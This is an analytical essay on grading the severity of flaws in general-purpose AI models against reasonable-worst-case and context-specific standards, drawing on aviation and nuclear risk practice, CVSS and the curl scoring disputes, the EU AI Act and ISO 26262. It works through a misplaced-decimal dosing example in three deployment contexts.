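Aircraft certification has a settled list of conditions. The FAA usually tells manufacturers to assign a probability of 1 to any condition the aircraft is designed for, such as landing in very low visibility, so they can't make a dangerous failure look rare by averaging foggy landings with clear ones. The agency does allow standard probabilities for some other conditions. Applied to a model meant for hospitals, the same rule would stop a developer from making a dangerous failure on the ward look rare by including use in the kitchen in the average.

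Aviation regulators can also exempt equipment for which the probability calculation would be meaningless. Emergency evacuation equipment, including escape routes and lighting, is exempt because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. The FAA could not define suitable scenarios, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Certain brake failures are exempt for a similar reason, but a separate rule prevents them from more than doubling the aircraft's stopping distance. A general-purpose model is more like evacuation equipment than an engine, because regulators would find its scenarios even harder to list than those for an emergency evacuation.

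### Farmer's objection to "credible"

Nuclear engineers disputed more broadly whether "credible" was a useful category at all. Around 1960, American regulators judged reactor sites partly by the "maximum credible accident". A 1957 government estimate put the possible toll of such an accident at 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, on harsh assumptions that included the worst weather and no containment building. The estimated probability ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor-year. For 100 reactors running for 40 years, the chance of at least one such accident would therefore range from about 4% to four in a million.

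In October 1960, some advisers who already distrusted the category of credible accidents told the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission that even the worst possible accident, one that engineers did not normally consider credible, should not kill a catastrophic number of people. They rejected a comparison with other industries' risks as premature, partly because they knew too little about the probability of reactor accidents.

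In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British specialist in reactor safety, argued more generally that there is no logical way to divide accidents into credible and incredible ones. An accident classed as incredible is often a combination of ordinary breakdowns, while one classed as credible may be extremely improbable. The division also harms design, because engineers must protect fully against an accident that barely counts as credible but may ignore one that barely doesn't, even if the second would be far worse.

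Farmer proposed considering the whole range of accidents, each with its probability. Farmer's graph plotted the size of a radioactive iodine release against its frequency per reactor-year, with a sloping line marking the limit. A release ten times as large had to be about thirty times as rare.

A similar line for AI would separate cases that worst-credible grading treats alike. Suppose the limit for all uses of a model is one accident every ten years that kills one person, and the line has the same slope as Farmer's. An accident that kills 100 people must then happen less than once every 10,000 years. The conversion flaw, at ten million errors a year, is almost exactly at the limit. Another flaw might have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a single accident that kills 100 people. Both flaws have 0.1 expected deaths a year, and both could get a 5 on a scale where one death is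 a 5, but the second flaw's accident is ten times as likely as the limit allows.

A boundary curve shows which foreseen risks are unacceptable, whereas a probability density function describes how likely accidents of each size are. Beninson and Lindell warned against confusing the two in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*. A developer could draw an excellent boundary without knowing where any of the model's flaws belong on the graph.

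Farmer's objection to a sharp boundary between credible and incredible outcomes is convincing, but anyone who adopts the line instead still has to decide how much use to count. A limit per reactor-year allows twice as many accidents in a country with twice as many reactors. Similarly, if the limit applies to each flaw separately, a hundred flaws just under it can together carry almost a hundred times the risk allowed for one.

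### What probabilistic risk assessment can supply for AI

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate such probabilities. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and estimate how likely each sequence is and how bad its consequences would be. If the failure rates of a plant's pumps, valves and power lines are known, engineers can combine those rates mathematically.

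*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the method for general-purpose systems. The assessor starts from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what it can act on, and traces paths from these to harm in society. For each path, the assessor estimates a likelihood band and a severity band, using test results, any earlier deployment of comparable systems, and expert judgment. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card and records the assumptions behind them.

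The bands are coarse, often an order of magnitude wide. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate precise probabilities for new or very rare events because historical data are scarce or nonexistent. They also give reasons why the usual engineering shortcuts fail. Nobody can divide a neural network neatly into parts with separate failure rates. Developers change a model through further training and new releases, so an old estimate may not apply to the current version. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

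The conversion error shows what coarse estimates can still settle. The chance of a death per error might be the product of three numbers:

- the share of errors that happen on a ward, one in 100,000
- the chance that the staff act on the wrong figure, one in 50
- the chance that the resulting dose kills the patient, one in 20

Their product is one in 100 million. If each could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 27 either way, putting it between about one in 2.7 billion and one in 3.7 million. That whole range is below a threshold of one in a million per error, so a grader who applies that threshold to a single error can exclude death without better data. Over ten million errors, the chance of at least one death could be anywhere from 0.4% to 93%, so a grader who requires a 10% yearly chance could not tell whether death counts.

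The three numbers also differ in how anyone could find them. Records or samples of use might reveal the first. Pharmacologists could estimate the third for a particular drug. The second depends on whether tired people check a plausible figure. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put probabilities on errors by flight crews, even though crews and their tasks are far more standardised. It instead requires manufacturers to verify that the crew will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. For the chatbot, the second number would have to come from expert judgment or from experiments that resemble a real ward.

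The survey of 272 experts can't fill this gap, because its exposure is everyone's use of every system over five years.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that any advance assessment of a critical system may be wrong, and mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. When the estimated probability is very small, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the estimate. Suppose a grader is 99% sure that the conversion error kills once in 100 million times, but allows a 1% chance that the analysis missed something and the true figure is one in 10,000. The overall probability that a single error kills is then just over one in a million, and a death that the grader had excluded becomes credible.

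Over ten million errors, the same doubt raises the chance of at least one death only from 9.5% to 10.4%. Measuring per use therefore keeps grades from rising as a model spreads, but it requires the grader to be very confident in very small probabilities. To exclude death here, the grader would have to be more than 99% sure that the analysis hasn't missed a danger of that size.

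## How software used everywhere has been graded

Security teams grade flaws in widely reused software without estimating how likely each flaw is to hurt someone, and often without knowing where the software runs. The maintainer of a program that converts images, for example, can't list every phone, website and hospital scanner that uses it. Their record is the closest thing to a test of worst-case grading for AI models.

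### The base score and its adjustments

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), first released in 2004, gives each vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) a score from 0 to 10. It belongs to FIRST, a US-based non-profit that helps security teams respond to incidents. Scores up to 3.9 are "low", up to 6.9 "medium", up to 8.9 "high", and from 9.0 "critical".

An analyst reaches the score by answering fixed questions. Some are about the attack, such as whether it works over a network, requires an account or needs a victim to click on something. Others are about what the attacker can then do, such as read data, change it or stop the system from working. For version 4.0, the current one, FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and ranked them with the Elo method used for chess players. The score therefore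 reflects an expert ranking, not an amount of harm.

Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, the maintainer of the software usually supplies a vulnerability's base score, which assumes "the reasonable worst-case impact across different deployed environments". Each organisation that uses the software can then adjust the score with threat metrics, which cover whether a working attack exists, and environmental metrics, which cover the organisation's own defences and the importance of the affected machine. FIRST strongly recommends these adjustments but doesn't require them, and an organisation that skips them gets a score that assumes the worst.

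The adjustments can move a score across almost the whole scale. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives a score of 9.3 to a flaw that lets a remote attacker take complete control of a network device. Putting the device behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7. Several more protections, including an intrusion prevention system and limits on what the attacker could read, change or shut down, lower it to 1.0. If, in addition, nobody has reported a working attack, the score falls to 0.1.

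### The rule for libraries

A library is code that other programs include. In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, FIRST (2019) added a rule for analysts who score a library by itself and can't account for every use. They should assume the "reasonable worst-case implementation scenario" and, where possible, state their assumptions. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* keeps the rule and its example with minor wording changes.

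The example is a library that converts images from one format to another. In a reasonable worst case, a program would receive images from strangers over a network and pass them to the library without checking them, so the analyst should assume that an attack can come over a network. If the library might run with either normal or high privileges, the analyst should assume high ones.

Anyone who scores a product that uses the library has to answer the scoring questions again for that product. If the product opens only files already on the computer, the attack counts as local, which lowers the score. If the product never calls the faulty functions, its score is 0. The library's own score remains higher, and both scores can be correct.

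Like the argument for giving almost every AI error a 5, this rule grades a bad case instead of an average one, but the case must be "reasonable". FIRST explains that a reasonable worst case need not be the worst anyone could imagine, and should match how people typically deploy and attack the software. The 2019 guide also ruled out configurations deliberately made vulnerable, for example by disabling security features, and those that the vendor's documentation warns against. Otherwise it defined "reasonable" as what most informed people would consider appropriate, ordinary or usual, which leaves about as much to the analyst's judgment as the FAA's "credible" does.

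A separate rule limits how far the analyst follows the consequences. Under version 3.1, the analyst stops at a "reasonable final impact" that they are confident an attacker can achieve. Version 4.0 uses the phrase "reasonable, final outcome" instead. Both versions give the same two examples. In the first, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. An attacker might use the password to take over the machine, but the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach a login prompt, so they count only the loss of secret data. In the second, the password leaks to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. That person can log out and log back in as the administrator, so the analyst counts full control.

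Under version 3.1, the leak to the whole internet scores 7.5 and the leak to the account holder scores 7.8, although an administrator might well worry more about the first. FIRST accepts such results to stop analysts from adding steps they can't support. An analyst who knows of another flaw that would complete the attack can publish a separate score for the chain, but has to identify the flaws in it. If one flaw lets a stranger run code with little effect and another lets an ordinary user take over the machine, the chain's score combines the stranger's easy access with the damage of a takeover.

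FIRST also allows several base scores for a single flaw, each labelled with the product version, platform or operating system it applies to. For example, a flaw might be easy to exploit on an old operating system but hard on a newer one with built-in protection. If the analyst publishes only one score instead of separating these cases, it must be the highest.

### Whether base scores crowd at the top

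According to rough figures in Risk Based Prioritization's guide for practitioners, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, about 15% of catalogued vulnerabilities are rated critical, about 60% high or critical, and more than 96% medium or above. In a set of 100 flaws with those proportions (15 critical, 45 high, 36 medium and 4 low), two picked at random would have different levels about 65% of the time, compared with 76% if the flaws were spread evenly over the four levels. Assuming a reasonable worst case seems to have pushed scores upward, and FIRST acknowledges concerns that many base scores are too high, but the scale is far from saturated.

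FIRST reported in 2019 that merchants who processed card payments had to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability with a severity score of 4.0 or more. More than 96% of vulnerabilities score that high, so the threshold barely helps a merchant decide which to repair first.

Scores can also cluster in the middle. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of about 40,000 vulnerabilities published between 1999 and 2009. Most had medium scores under an older version of CVSS, which made them hard to prioritise. All these figures cover software in general, so scores for libraries alone might be higher.

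### The disputes over curl

curl is a free tool and library for transferring data over the internet. It has more than twenty billion installations, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The curl team doesn't use CVSS. It rates each vulnerability low, medium, high or critical, based on its knowledge of the code and of how people use it. But the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, known as CVE, has room for a CVSS score, and US agencies have filled it in when the curl team left it empty.

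In late 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the curl flaw CVE-2024-11053 a CVSS score of 9.1. The curl team had rated it low because the risk was small and the flaw mattered only in special circumstances. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), Stenberg recounts asking CISA to lower the score at least to 5.3, the result from a CVSS calculator. CISA cut it to 3.4 less than ninety minutes later.

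An earlier dispute was about CVE-2023-27536. curl keeps connections open to reuse them. If a program made a second request with a different setting for passing on the user's credentials, curl could wrongly reuse the first connection, along with its access rights. The curl team rated the flaw's severity as low. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 9.8, then 7.2 after Stenberg complained, then 5.9 after he complained again. Stenberg had proposed 4.4, though he argued that the flaw deserved a low rating and that CVSS seemed unable to produce one.

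Stenberg argues that CVSS works only for someone who knows exactly when and how people use a product. It has no input for whether a flaw affects only a few users or an unusual platform. A single score for software that runs everywhere will therefore be wrong for many of its users, and Stenberg would prefer every user or distributor to set scores for their own uses.

Wrong scores also cause harm. Stenberg describes security scanners that raise an alarm about any software with a score above some threshold, and companies whose contracts require them to deal with such alarms within a fixed number of days. Some Windows users responded by deleting the copy of curl that came with their operating system, and then had problems because it was missing.

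Defenders of CVSS reply that the base score was only ever a starting point. heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*, a news report on the dispute, cites one commenter's view that the system already lets people adjust scores for time and environment, but they do so too rarely. A member of the CVSS working group told Stenberg that the group was discussing how library maintainers could publish a score for each platform. Stenberg doubted that this would be enough, since no single score can work for every environment.

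The reply describes the design correctly and is largely consistent with Stenberg's view of who should do the scoring. Nobody's use of curl changed in the ninety minutes between the scores of 9.1 and 3.4, so the 9.1 looks like a misunderstanding of the flaw that better information corrected. That makes it weak evidence against assuming a reasonable worst case. A former maintainer of another library described a clearer mistake in a comment on Stenberg's 2023 post. NVD had given a 7.5 to each of two memory leaks that existed only in the library's test code. By the logic of the library rule, products that never ran the test code should have scored 0.

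The curl team and the agencies also used slightly different criteria. The team considers how common the dangerous circumstances are, whereas FIRST excludes the number of customers affected from CVSS. The team had rated 28% of the 145 vulnerabilities curl had published by mid-2023 as high or critical, less than half the share in the whole catalogue. Some of that gap may come from the team's knowledge of how people use curl, and some from curl having milder flaws.

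One commenter asked how Stenberg could trust the team's guesses without any control over how people use the software. Another recalled a 2016 post in which Stenberg had complained that a rating was too low. Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, had given a moderate rating to a flaw that let an attacker write a single byte in the wrong place, and someone then used it in an attack that took over the whole machine. Stenberg had concluded that a flaw that looks harmless can be one step in a long chain. In reply to the commenter, Stenberg said that rating every potential security bug high or critical "because you never know" would make the ratings pointless, which is the worry about saturation.

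### The Linux kernel's refusal to grade

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on everything from phones to data centres. *CVEs*, the kernel project's policy on numbering vulnerabilities, starts from a premise much like the one about AI errors. Because the kernel sits so deep in a system, "almost any bug might be exploitable" to compromise its security, and often nobody can tell whether a bug is exploitable when it is fixed. The team, which calls itself overly cautious, therefore assigns a CVE number to any bugfix it identifies as potentially relevant to security.

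A CVE number only identifies a vulnerability, and Stenberg notes that the kernel team doesn't publish even a rough severity level. The team also leaves users to judge which vulnerabilities matter to them, because it doesn't know which parts of the kernel they run or, in the words of its policy, "your use case." Any one system uses only a small part of the code, so many vulnerabilities will be irrelevant to it. The team advises everyone to install all the released changes together.

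This is a consistent response to unknown uses, but it makes prioritising hard for users who can't install everything at once. A long list without grades helps them no more than a list on which every entry is graded critical.

The policy would also do little to help an AI developer decide what to repair first. The kernel team assigns numbers automatically only after a fix is available and part of a supported release. By then the repair is done, and the remaining decision is whether to install it. A developer with 100 unrepaired flaws and enough engineers to repair only ten can't follow the advice to take every fix.

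### How often users adjust the score

Everything in the defence of CVSS depends on users making the adjustments. The best direct evidence is a survey that Wunder and colleagues ran in the winter of 2020–21 with 196 people who assess vulnerabilities with CVSS. *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, the published tally of answers, shows how their workplaces mainly used the base score:

| Use of the base score | Respondents | Share |
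|---|---|---|
| Without adaptation | 108 | 55% |
| Adapted with environmental metrics only | 26 | 13% |
| Adapted with temporal metrics only | 14 | 7% |
| Adapted with both | 25 | 13% |
| Other, don't know, or base score not used | 23 | 12% |

Temporal metrics are the older version of threat metrics. Only about a quarter of the respondents worked where people routinely adjusted scores for the local environment, although 113 of the 196 thought that users should adapt the base score in some way. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through security mailing lists and technology news sites, so they may have been more careful than most. The survey also predates version 4.0, whose guidance puts more emphasis on adjustment.

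Many analysts were not producing the intended base score. When asked how they usually judged impact, 65 respondents chose the reasonable worst case, as the rules require, while 121 chose a realistic scenario that might take account of a particular company or piece of software. Staff at another company who receive such a score can't tell whose circumstances it already includes, so they might adjust for a firewall that the analyst had already counted.

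The respondents also disagreed about individual flaws. Ninety-seven of them scored a common type of web vulnerability, in which a victim who follows a malicious link runs the attacker's code. Three rated its severity none, 3 low, 49 medium, 31 high and 11 critical. Nine months later, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the participants to score the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity ratings. Even so, 80% of the participants in the main survey found CVSS helpful for assessing vulnerabilities.

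Missing context seems to explain some of the difficulty. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge impact, compared with 8 times for whether an attack would come over a network and 3 times for whether a victim had to take part. The worst-case rule is meant to let analysts judge impact without knowing the setting, but many evidently found that hard.

Publishers rarely make the adjustments for their readers. *Navigating the Patchwork* (Thompson, Boshar et al., 2025) examined the public security advisories of 718 organisations. Of those that published CVSS information, 95% gave no environmental metrics and 83.9% gave no temporal ones. The lack of environmental metrics is expected under FIRST's division of work, because a vendor can't see its customers' networks. But the paper also cites a survey in which few system administrators assessed the risk to their own systems.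 Most lacked the time or expertise and relied on published severity ratings.

FIRST describes environmental adjustment without threat information as rare. An organisation has to produce the environmental data itself, usually from an inventory of its machines, and keep it up to date. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management*, Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys predicted that organisations without the staff to do this would leave the fields empty and use the supplier's score. Threat information is easier to get, because public lists record which flaws have known attacks. Leaving it out makes a large difference, because the default score assumes a working attack exists, but only 3% to 5% of catalogued vulnerabilities have a known one.

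When published scores for a flaw differ, users may not be able to tell which one fits their own system. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2025) compares scores from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with those from the US standards agency NIST. For a flaw called CVE-2024-25637, only GitHub considered the attack complex, and only NIST thought a user had to take part. Both were scoring the flaw for users in general, so neither score takes a particular user's system into account.

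### Where the comparison with AI models holds and fails

AI models are hard to grade for the same reasons software libraries are. Other companies build them into products that the original developer may never see, and a flaw can affect many of those products at once. It makes sense for the developer, who understands the flaw, to supply a base grade, and for each product's maker, who understands the setting, to adjust it. But the evidence from CVSS suggests that many product makers wouldn't adjust the grade.

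The rule about final impact could also apply to a general-purpose model. Suppose the developer knows only that the model sometimes misplaces a decimal point. Whether a nurse would rely on the figure and whether a pharmacist would catch the mistake are as uncertain as the login prompt in FIRST's example. An analyst who followed FIRST would grade only the wrong number and leave any resulting death for the hospital to assess, since the hospital knows its own checks. The grade would distinguish a tenfold error from a rounding error, but it would describe the output rather than the harm, so it wouldn't belong on a scale that runs from minor injuries to deaths.

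CVSS probably avoids saturation in part because its worst base outcome is limited to a complete loss of control over the affected computers and those connected to them. FIRST leaves financial losses and threats to life or property for organisations to consider separately. Version 4.0 has a supplemental metric for human safety, but it doesn't change the score. Before any adjustment, a flaw that gives an attacker full control scores the same on a cafeteria menu screen as on a hospital's records server. The severity scale for hijacked AI agents, which grades what an agent did, works in much the same way. CVSS is therefore encouraging evidence for grading what a system does wrong, but it provides little evidence about whether a scale of harm to people would stay bounded.

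The comparison is also weaker for accidents, because CVSS assumes an attacker with advanced knowledge of the target. An attacker can search millions of installations for the one with the worst defences, so the rarity of a dangerous configuration offers little protection. Nobody directs a conversion error at a hospital ward, so it occurs there only as often as staff ask for conversions and the model gets them wrong. This makes the amount of use far more important for accidents. CVSS is a better guide to flaws that people can exploit deliberately, such as wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

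A score of 0 would be harder to justify for an AI product. An engineer can often establish from a program's code that it never calls a faulty function. A language model has no separate function for converting ounces, and as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, nobody can divide a neural network neatly into parts. A product built to pass every calculation to a calculator might come close to 0, but its maker would still have to test whether the model sometimes answers without the calculator, and could miss the cases where it does.

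Finally, CVSS relies on an organisation between the maintainer and the people who could be harmed, with staff who can adjust the score. The baker asks the chatbot directly, and has no inventory of machines and no reason to look up a flaw's score. For uses like that, only the developer can make the adjustment.

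## Fixing the grade to a stated deployment context

CVSS starts with a score for the software and leaves each user to adjust it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) instead recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper, which reappeared on a preprint server in 2026.

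Khlaaf observes that most AI audits examine a system's general properties without specifying where it will be used. For a general-purpose model, this makes the risk "intractable" to evaluate because there are so many applications. Khlaaf doesn't prove that a general assessment is impossible, and a grader might make some progress by examining a sample of uses. But a grader can never be sure of having finished looking for the worst credible outcome across all uses, as they can for a single described use.

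### Khlaaf's operational design domain

Khlaaf borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or a storm, so its developer writes down the conditions it is meant for. Khlaaf proposes five categories for doing the same with AI in general:

- the application, such as human health, law or education
- the people involved, including users, people whose data the system uses, and anyone who is supposed to check its output
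- the "vector", or part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics of the people affected, such as age, disability or language
- the assets at stake, such as money, data or computing equipment

The assessor fixes the application, then works through the other categories and looks for hazards that arise when they interact. One of Khlaaf's examples is software that classifies images of skin as cancerous or benign. The application is human health, the vector is the training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the training data represent some groups poorly, so the software may miss cancer on darker skin.

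Each hazard then gets one of four severity categories, adapted from the Department of Defense's standard. The numbers run in the opposite direction to the five-level scale, with 1 as the worst:

| Category | Harm to people | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability or "direct harm" | Significant loss of systems or assets, or significant and irreversible environmental damage |
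| 2 Critical | Manipulation, radicalisation, incitement or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm, or consequential errors for many people | Considerable loss of assets, or significant but reversible environmental damage |
| 3 Major | Injury, or consequential errors for a few people | Moderate loss of assets, or reversible environmental damage |
| 4 Minor | Injury or consequential errors without long-term harm | Negligible loss of assets, or minimal environmental damage |

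The assessor combines the category with a letter for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), to get a "hazard risk index". The skin cancer hazard gets 2B, for critical and probable. Developers then add mitigations, recalculate the index and repeat until they have removed all undesirable risk.

The index has 20 possible values, so it could distinguish between hazards even if every hazard in an application were catastrophic. But Khlaaf treats estimating likelihood as outside the paper's scope and calls failure probabilities for AI an open problem. Without a method for choosing the likelihood letter, the assessor can rely only on the severity category, and a single death is enough to place a hazard in the highest one.

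Khlaaf compares the proposal to type certification, in which aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. Regulators have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every domain. Khlaaf therefore thinks that insisting on first evaluating general-purpose models for all conceivable tasks would be unproductive and contrary to established safety practice.

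The comparison supports starting with a described use, but it doesn't settle how narrow the description should be. A single type certificate can cover an airliner on many routes because the conditions that matter to the aircraft are fairly well understood and trained crews keep the aircraft within its limits. Most people who use a chatbot have no such training, and may not know that its developer intended any limits.

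### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion by thinking about misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question about a model is meaningful only if it specifies a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is a phishing email, which might tell the recipient about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. A legitimate work email could say the same. The phishing email is malicious because of the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A developer who wanted to be certain that a model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with biological weapons, since most of the questions a would-be terrorist needs to ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. They conclude that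 defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

The argument is weaker for the misplaced decimal point. Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to accidents, and they exclude people's overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they think studying the model makes sense. A tester can measure how often a model misplaces a decimal point without knowing who is asking. But the tester can't determine from the error rate alone whether anyone will be hurt, so a severity grade still requires a context.

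Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment. O'Keefe considers blanket statements that exclude either kind unhelpful. This is plainly right for the conversion error, because retraining the model could remove the error in both a hospital ward and a kitchen. But O'Keefe's point is about where to make the repair, and a developer with many possible repairs still needs to know the deployment settings to decide which is urgent.

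Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that context affects harm, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). One of their examples was a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) puts a poor description of the operational design domain first on its list of hazards. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler, more specialised systems for many safety-critical settings.

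The disagreement is over whether a deployment context has to be a single use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. It holds that the context need not be a single use and will often be a widespread deployment in which many people use the system in open-ended ways. The developer would describe that context partly by who has access to the system and how they access it.

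That seems reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, since it has to make one decision covering all the uses. It helps less with worst-credible-outcome grading, because a context described as "anyone can ask anything" doesn't exclude the hospital ward.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

European law also assesses AI systems by their use. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour.

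Under *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system has to evaluate the risks of its intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any further risks that emerge from data collected after release. The provider of a hospital dosing system would therefore have to consider the foreseeable case of a tired nurse skipping a step in the instructions. *Recital 65* adds that the instructions should describe foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, so that the organisation deploying the system can take them into account.

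The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). But a chatbot built on a general-purpose model is a system, so its provider still has to work out its intended purpose. The rules for high-risk systems will take effect in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery that other EU safety laws already cover.

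The intended purpose of a chatbot is unclear if people can use it for almost anything. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out one reading, in which the user defines a multi-purpose system's purpose by choosing what to do with it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are stricter. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

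The guidelines aren't binding and cover only whether a system counts as high-risk, but a grader could borrow their approach. A provider that sold a tutor only to schools, and described it that way everywhere, could leave the hospital ward out of the grade, which would then stay bounded. A chatbot advertised for every purpose is the kind of product that raised the worry about saturation, and its provider would have to include the ward, so its grade wouldn't stay bounded.

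### Assumed conditions of use in car safety

Car makers buy chips from suppliers who may not know which car a chip will end up in. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a procedure for such parts. Its guidance has a clause on the "safety element out of context", a part developed without a specific vehicle system in mind (ISO, 2012).

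The supplier assumes a plausible context instead. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) describes how a supplier assumes hazards and safety goals, derives requirements from them, and shows that the part meets those requirements under the assumed conditions. The conditions might include electrical limits, response times and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. The supplier lists them in a safety manual that explains how the car maker must install and test the part.

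Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a chip maker's safety manual, requires whoever builds the chip into a larger system to verify and fulfil every listed assumption. According to Renesas, another chip maker, engineers carry out an impact analysis if an assumption doesn't fit the new system.

An AI developer could attach conditions to a severity grade in the same way. A hospital that read "This flaw is a 4 if a pharmacist checks every dose" would know what to confirm before relying on the grade. A company that uses the system to answer questions from patients at home would see that the condition doesn't hold and that it needs a new assessment.

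A user who skips the CVSS adjustments usually gets a score that is too high, whereas a conditional grade that assumes a pharmacist is present is too low for anyone without one. If companies that build on AI models failed to check such assumptions as often as CVSS users skip the adjustments, conditional grades would be more dangerous than CVSS scores.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish "downstream" safety, in which engineers assess a system in its context of use, from "upstream" safety, which concerns dangers beyond any specific application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. A developer who issued conditional grades would have to add downstream assumptions to upstream work, and some would be hard to check. A hospital would need a long study to find out how often its pharmacists miss a wrong dose, whereas a car maker can measure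 a voltage. Like CVSS, conditional grades also need an organisation between the developer and the user, which is missing when the baker uses the model directly.

### The decimal point in three contexts

Suppose three products use the model that misplaces decimal points. One helps pupils with maths homework. Another converts drug doses for hospital staff, and a pharmacist checks each order. The third answers questions from patients who take medicines at home, and nobody checks its answers.

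On a scale where serious injury is a 4 and death is a 5, the grader counts a level of harm as credible if one wrong answer has at least a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm that bad or worse. In the hospital, staff act on one wrong figure in 50, and the pharmacist misses one wrong dose in 20. At home, patients act on half of the wrong figures. In both places, one in 20 of the wrong doses that patients take is fatal, and one in four causes at least a serious injury.

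| Context | Chance of at least serious injury, per wrong answer | Chance of death, per wrong answer | Grade | What the grader has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework tutor | Negligible | Negligible | 1 | What exercises pupils do, and whether they use the answers for anything else |
| Hospital with a pharmacist's check | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 4 | Which drugs staff convert, how often they act on wrong figures, and how often the pharmacist misses one |
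| Patient at home | 1 in 8 | 1 in 40 | 5 | Which medicines patients ask about, and how often they act on wrong figures |

The 5 is the easiest grade to support, since it takes only one dangerous medicine and a patient likely to trust the answer. A 1 requires evidence that no serious route to harm exists. If some pupils used the tutor to work out how much acid to dilute in a school laboratory, its grade might rise to a 3 or a 4, and a grader told only that the tutor was for homework could easily miss that.

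The hospital's grade depends on the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, death would count as a credible outcome and the grade would be 5. The pharmacist would have to miss fewer than one wrong dose in 1,000 to bring the grade back to 4.

Once the grader has fixed the contexts, the grades no longer rise as more products use the model. A new medical product doesn't affect the tutor's grade, because the two are separate contexts. But the developer now has three grades for one flaw. If the developer needs a single number and takes the highest, the result is a 5 again. To use all three, the developer has to decide how much each context should count, perhaps from measured patterns of use.

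Many flaws can still share the same grade within a context. Suppose 60 of the model's 100 flaws could corrupt a dose or an instruction, and all of them get a 5 in the product for patients. If the other 40 are spread evenly over the remaining grades, 3,000 of the 4,950 pairs of flaws, or about 61%, have different grades, which still helps an engineer choose what to repair.

Grading might work less well for the tutor. If 95 flaws get a 1 and five get a 2, only 475 pairs of flaws have different grades, the same number as when 95 get a 5 and five get a 4. The tutor's company could devise a finer scale, perhaps based on how badly an answer misleads a pupil, but its grades would no longer be comparable with the hospital's.

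### Who knows the context

The companies that build these products know much more about their contexts than the model's developer does. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of RobotCorp, a firm that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write and submit software changes. RobotCorp takes responsibility for showing that its configured version is safe, including the permissions it has granted, but not for the underlying model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) supports this division, since prompts, connected tools and users' working habits can materially change the risks.

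RobotCorp may know little about the model's flaws, however. It could grade this flaw for its own product only if the developer told it that conversions sometimes go wrong and under what conditions.

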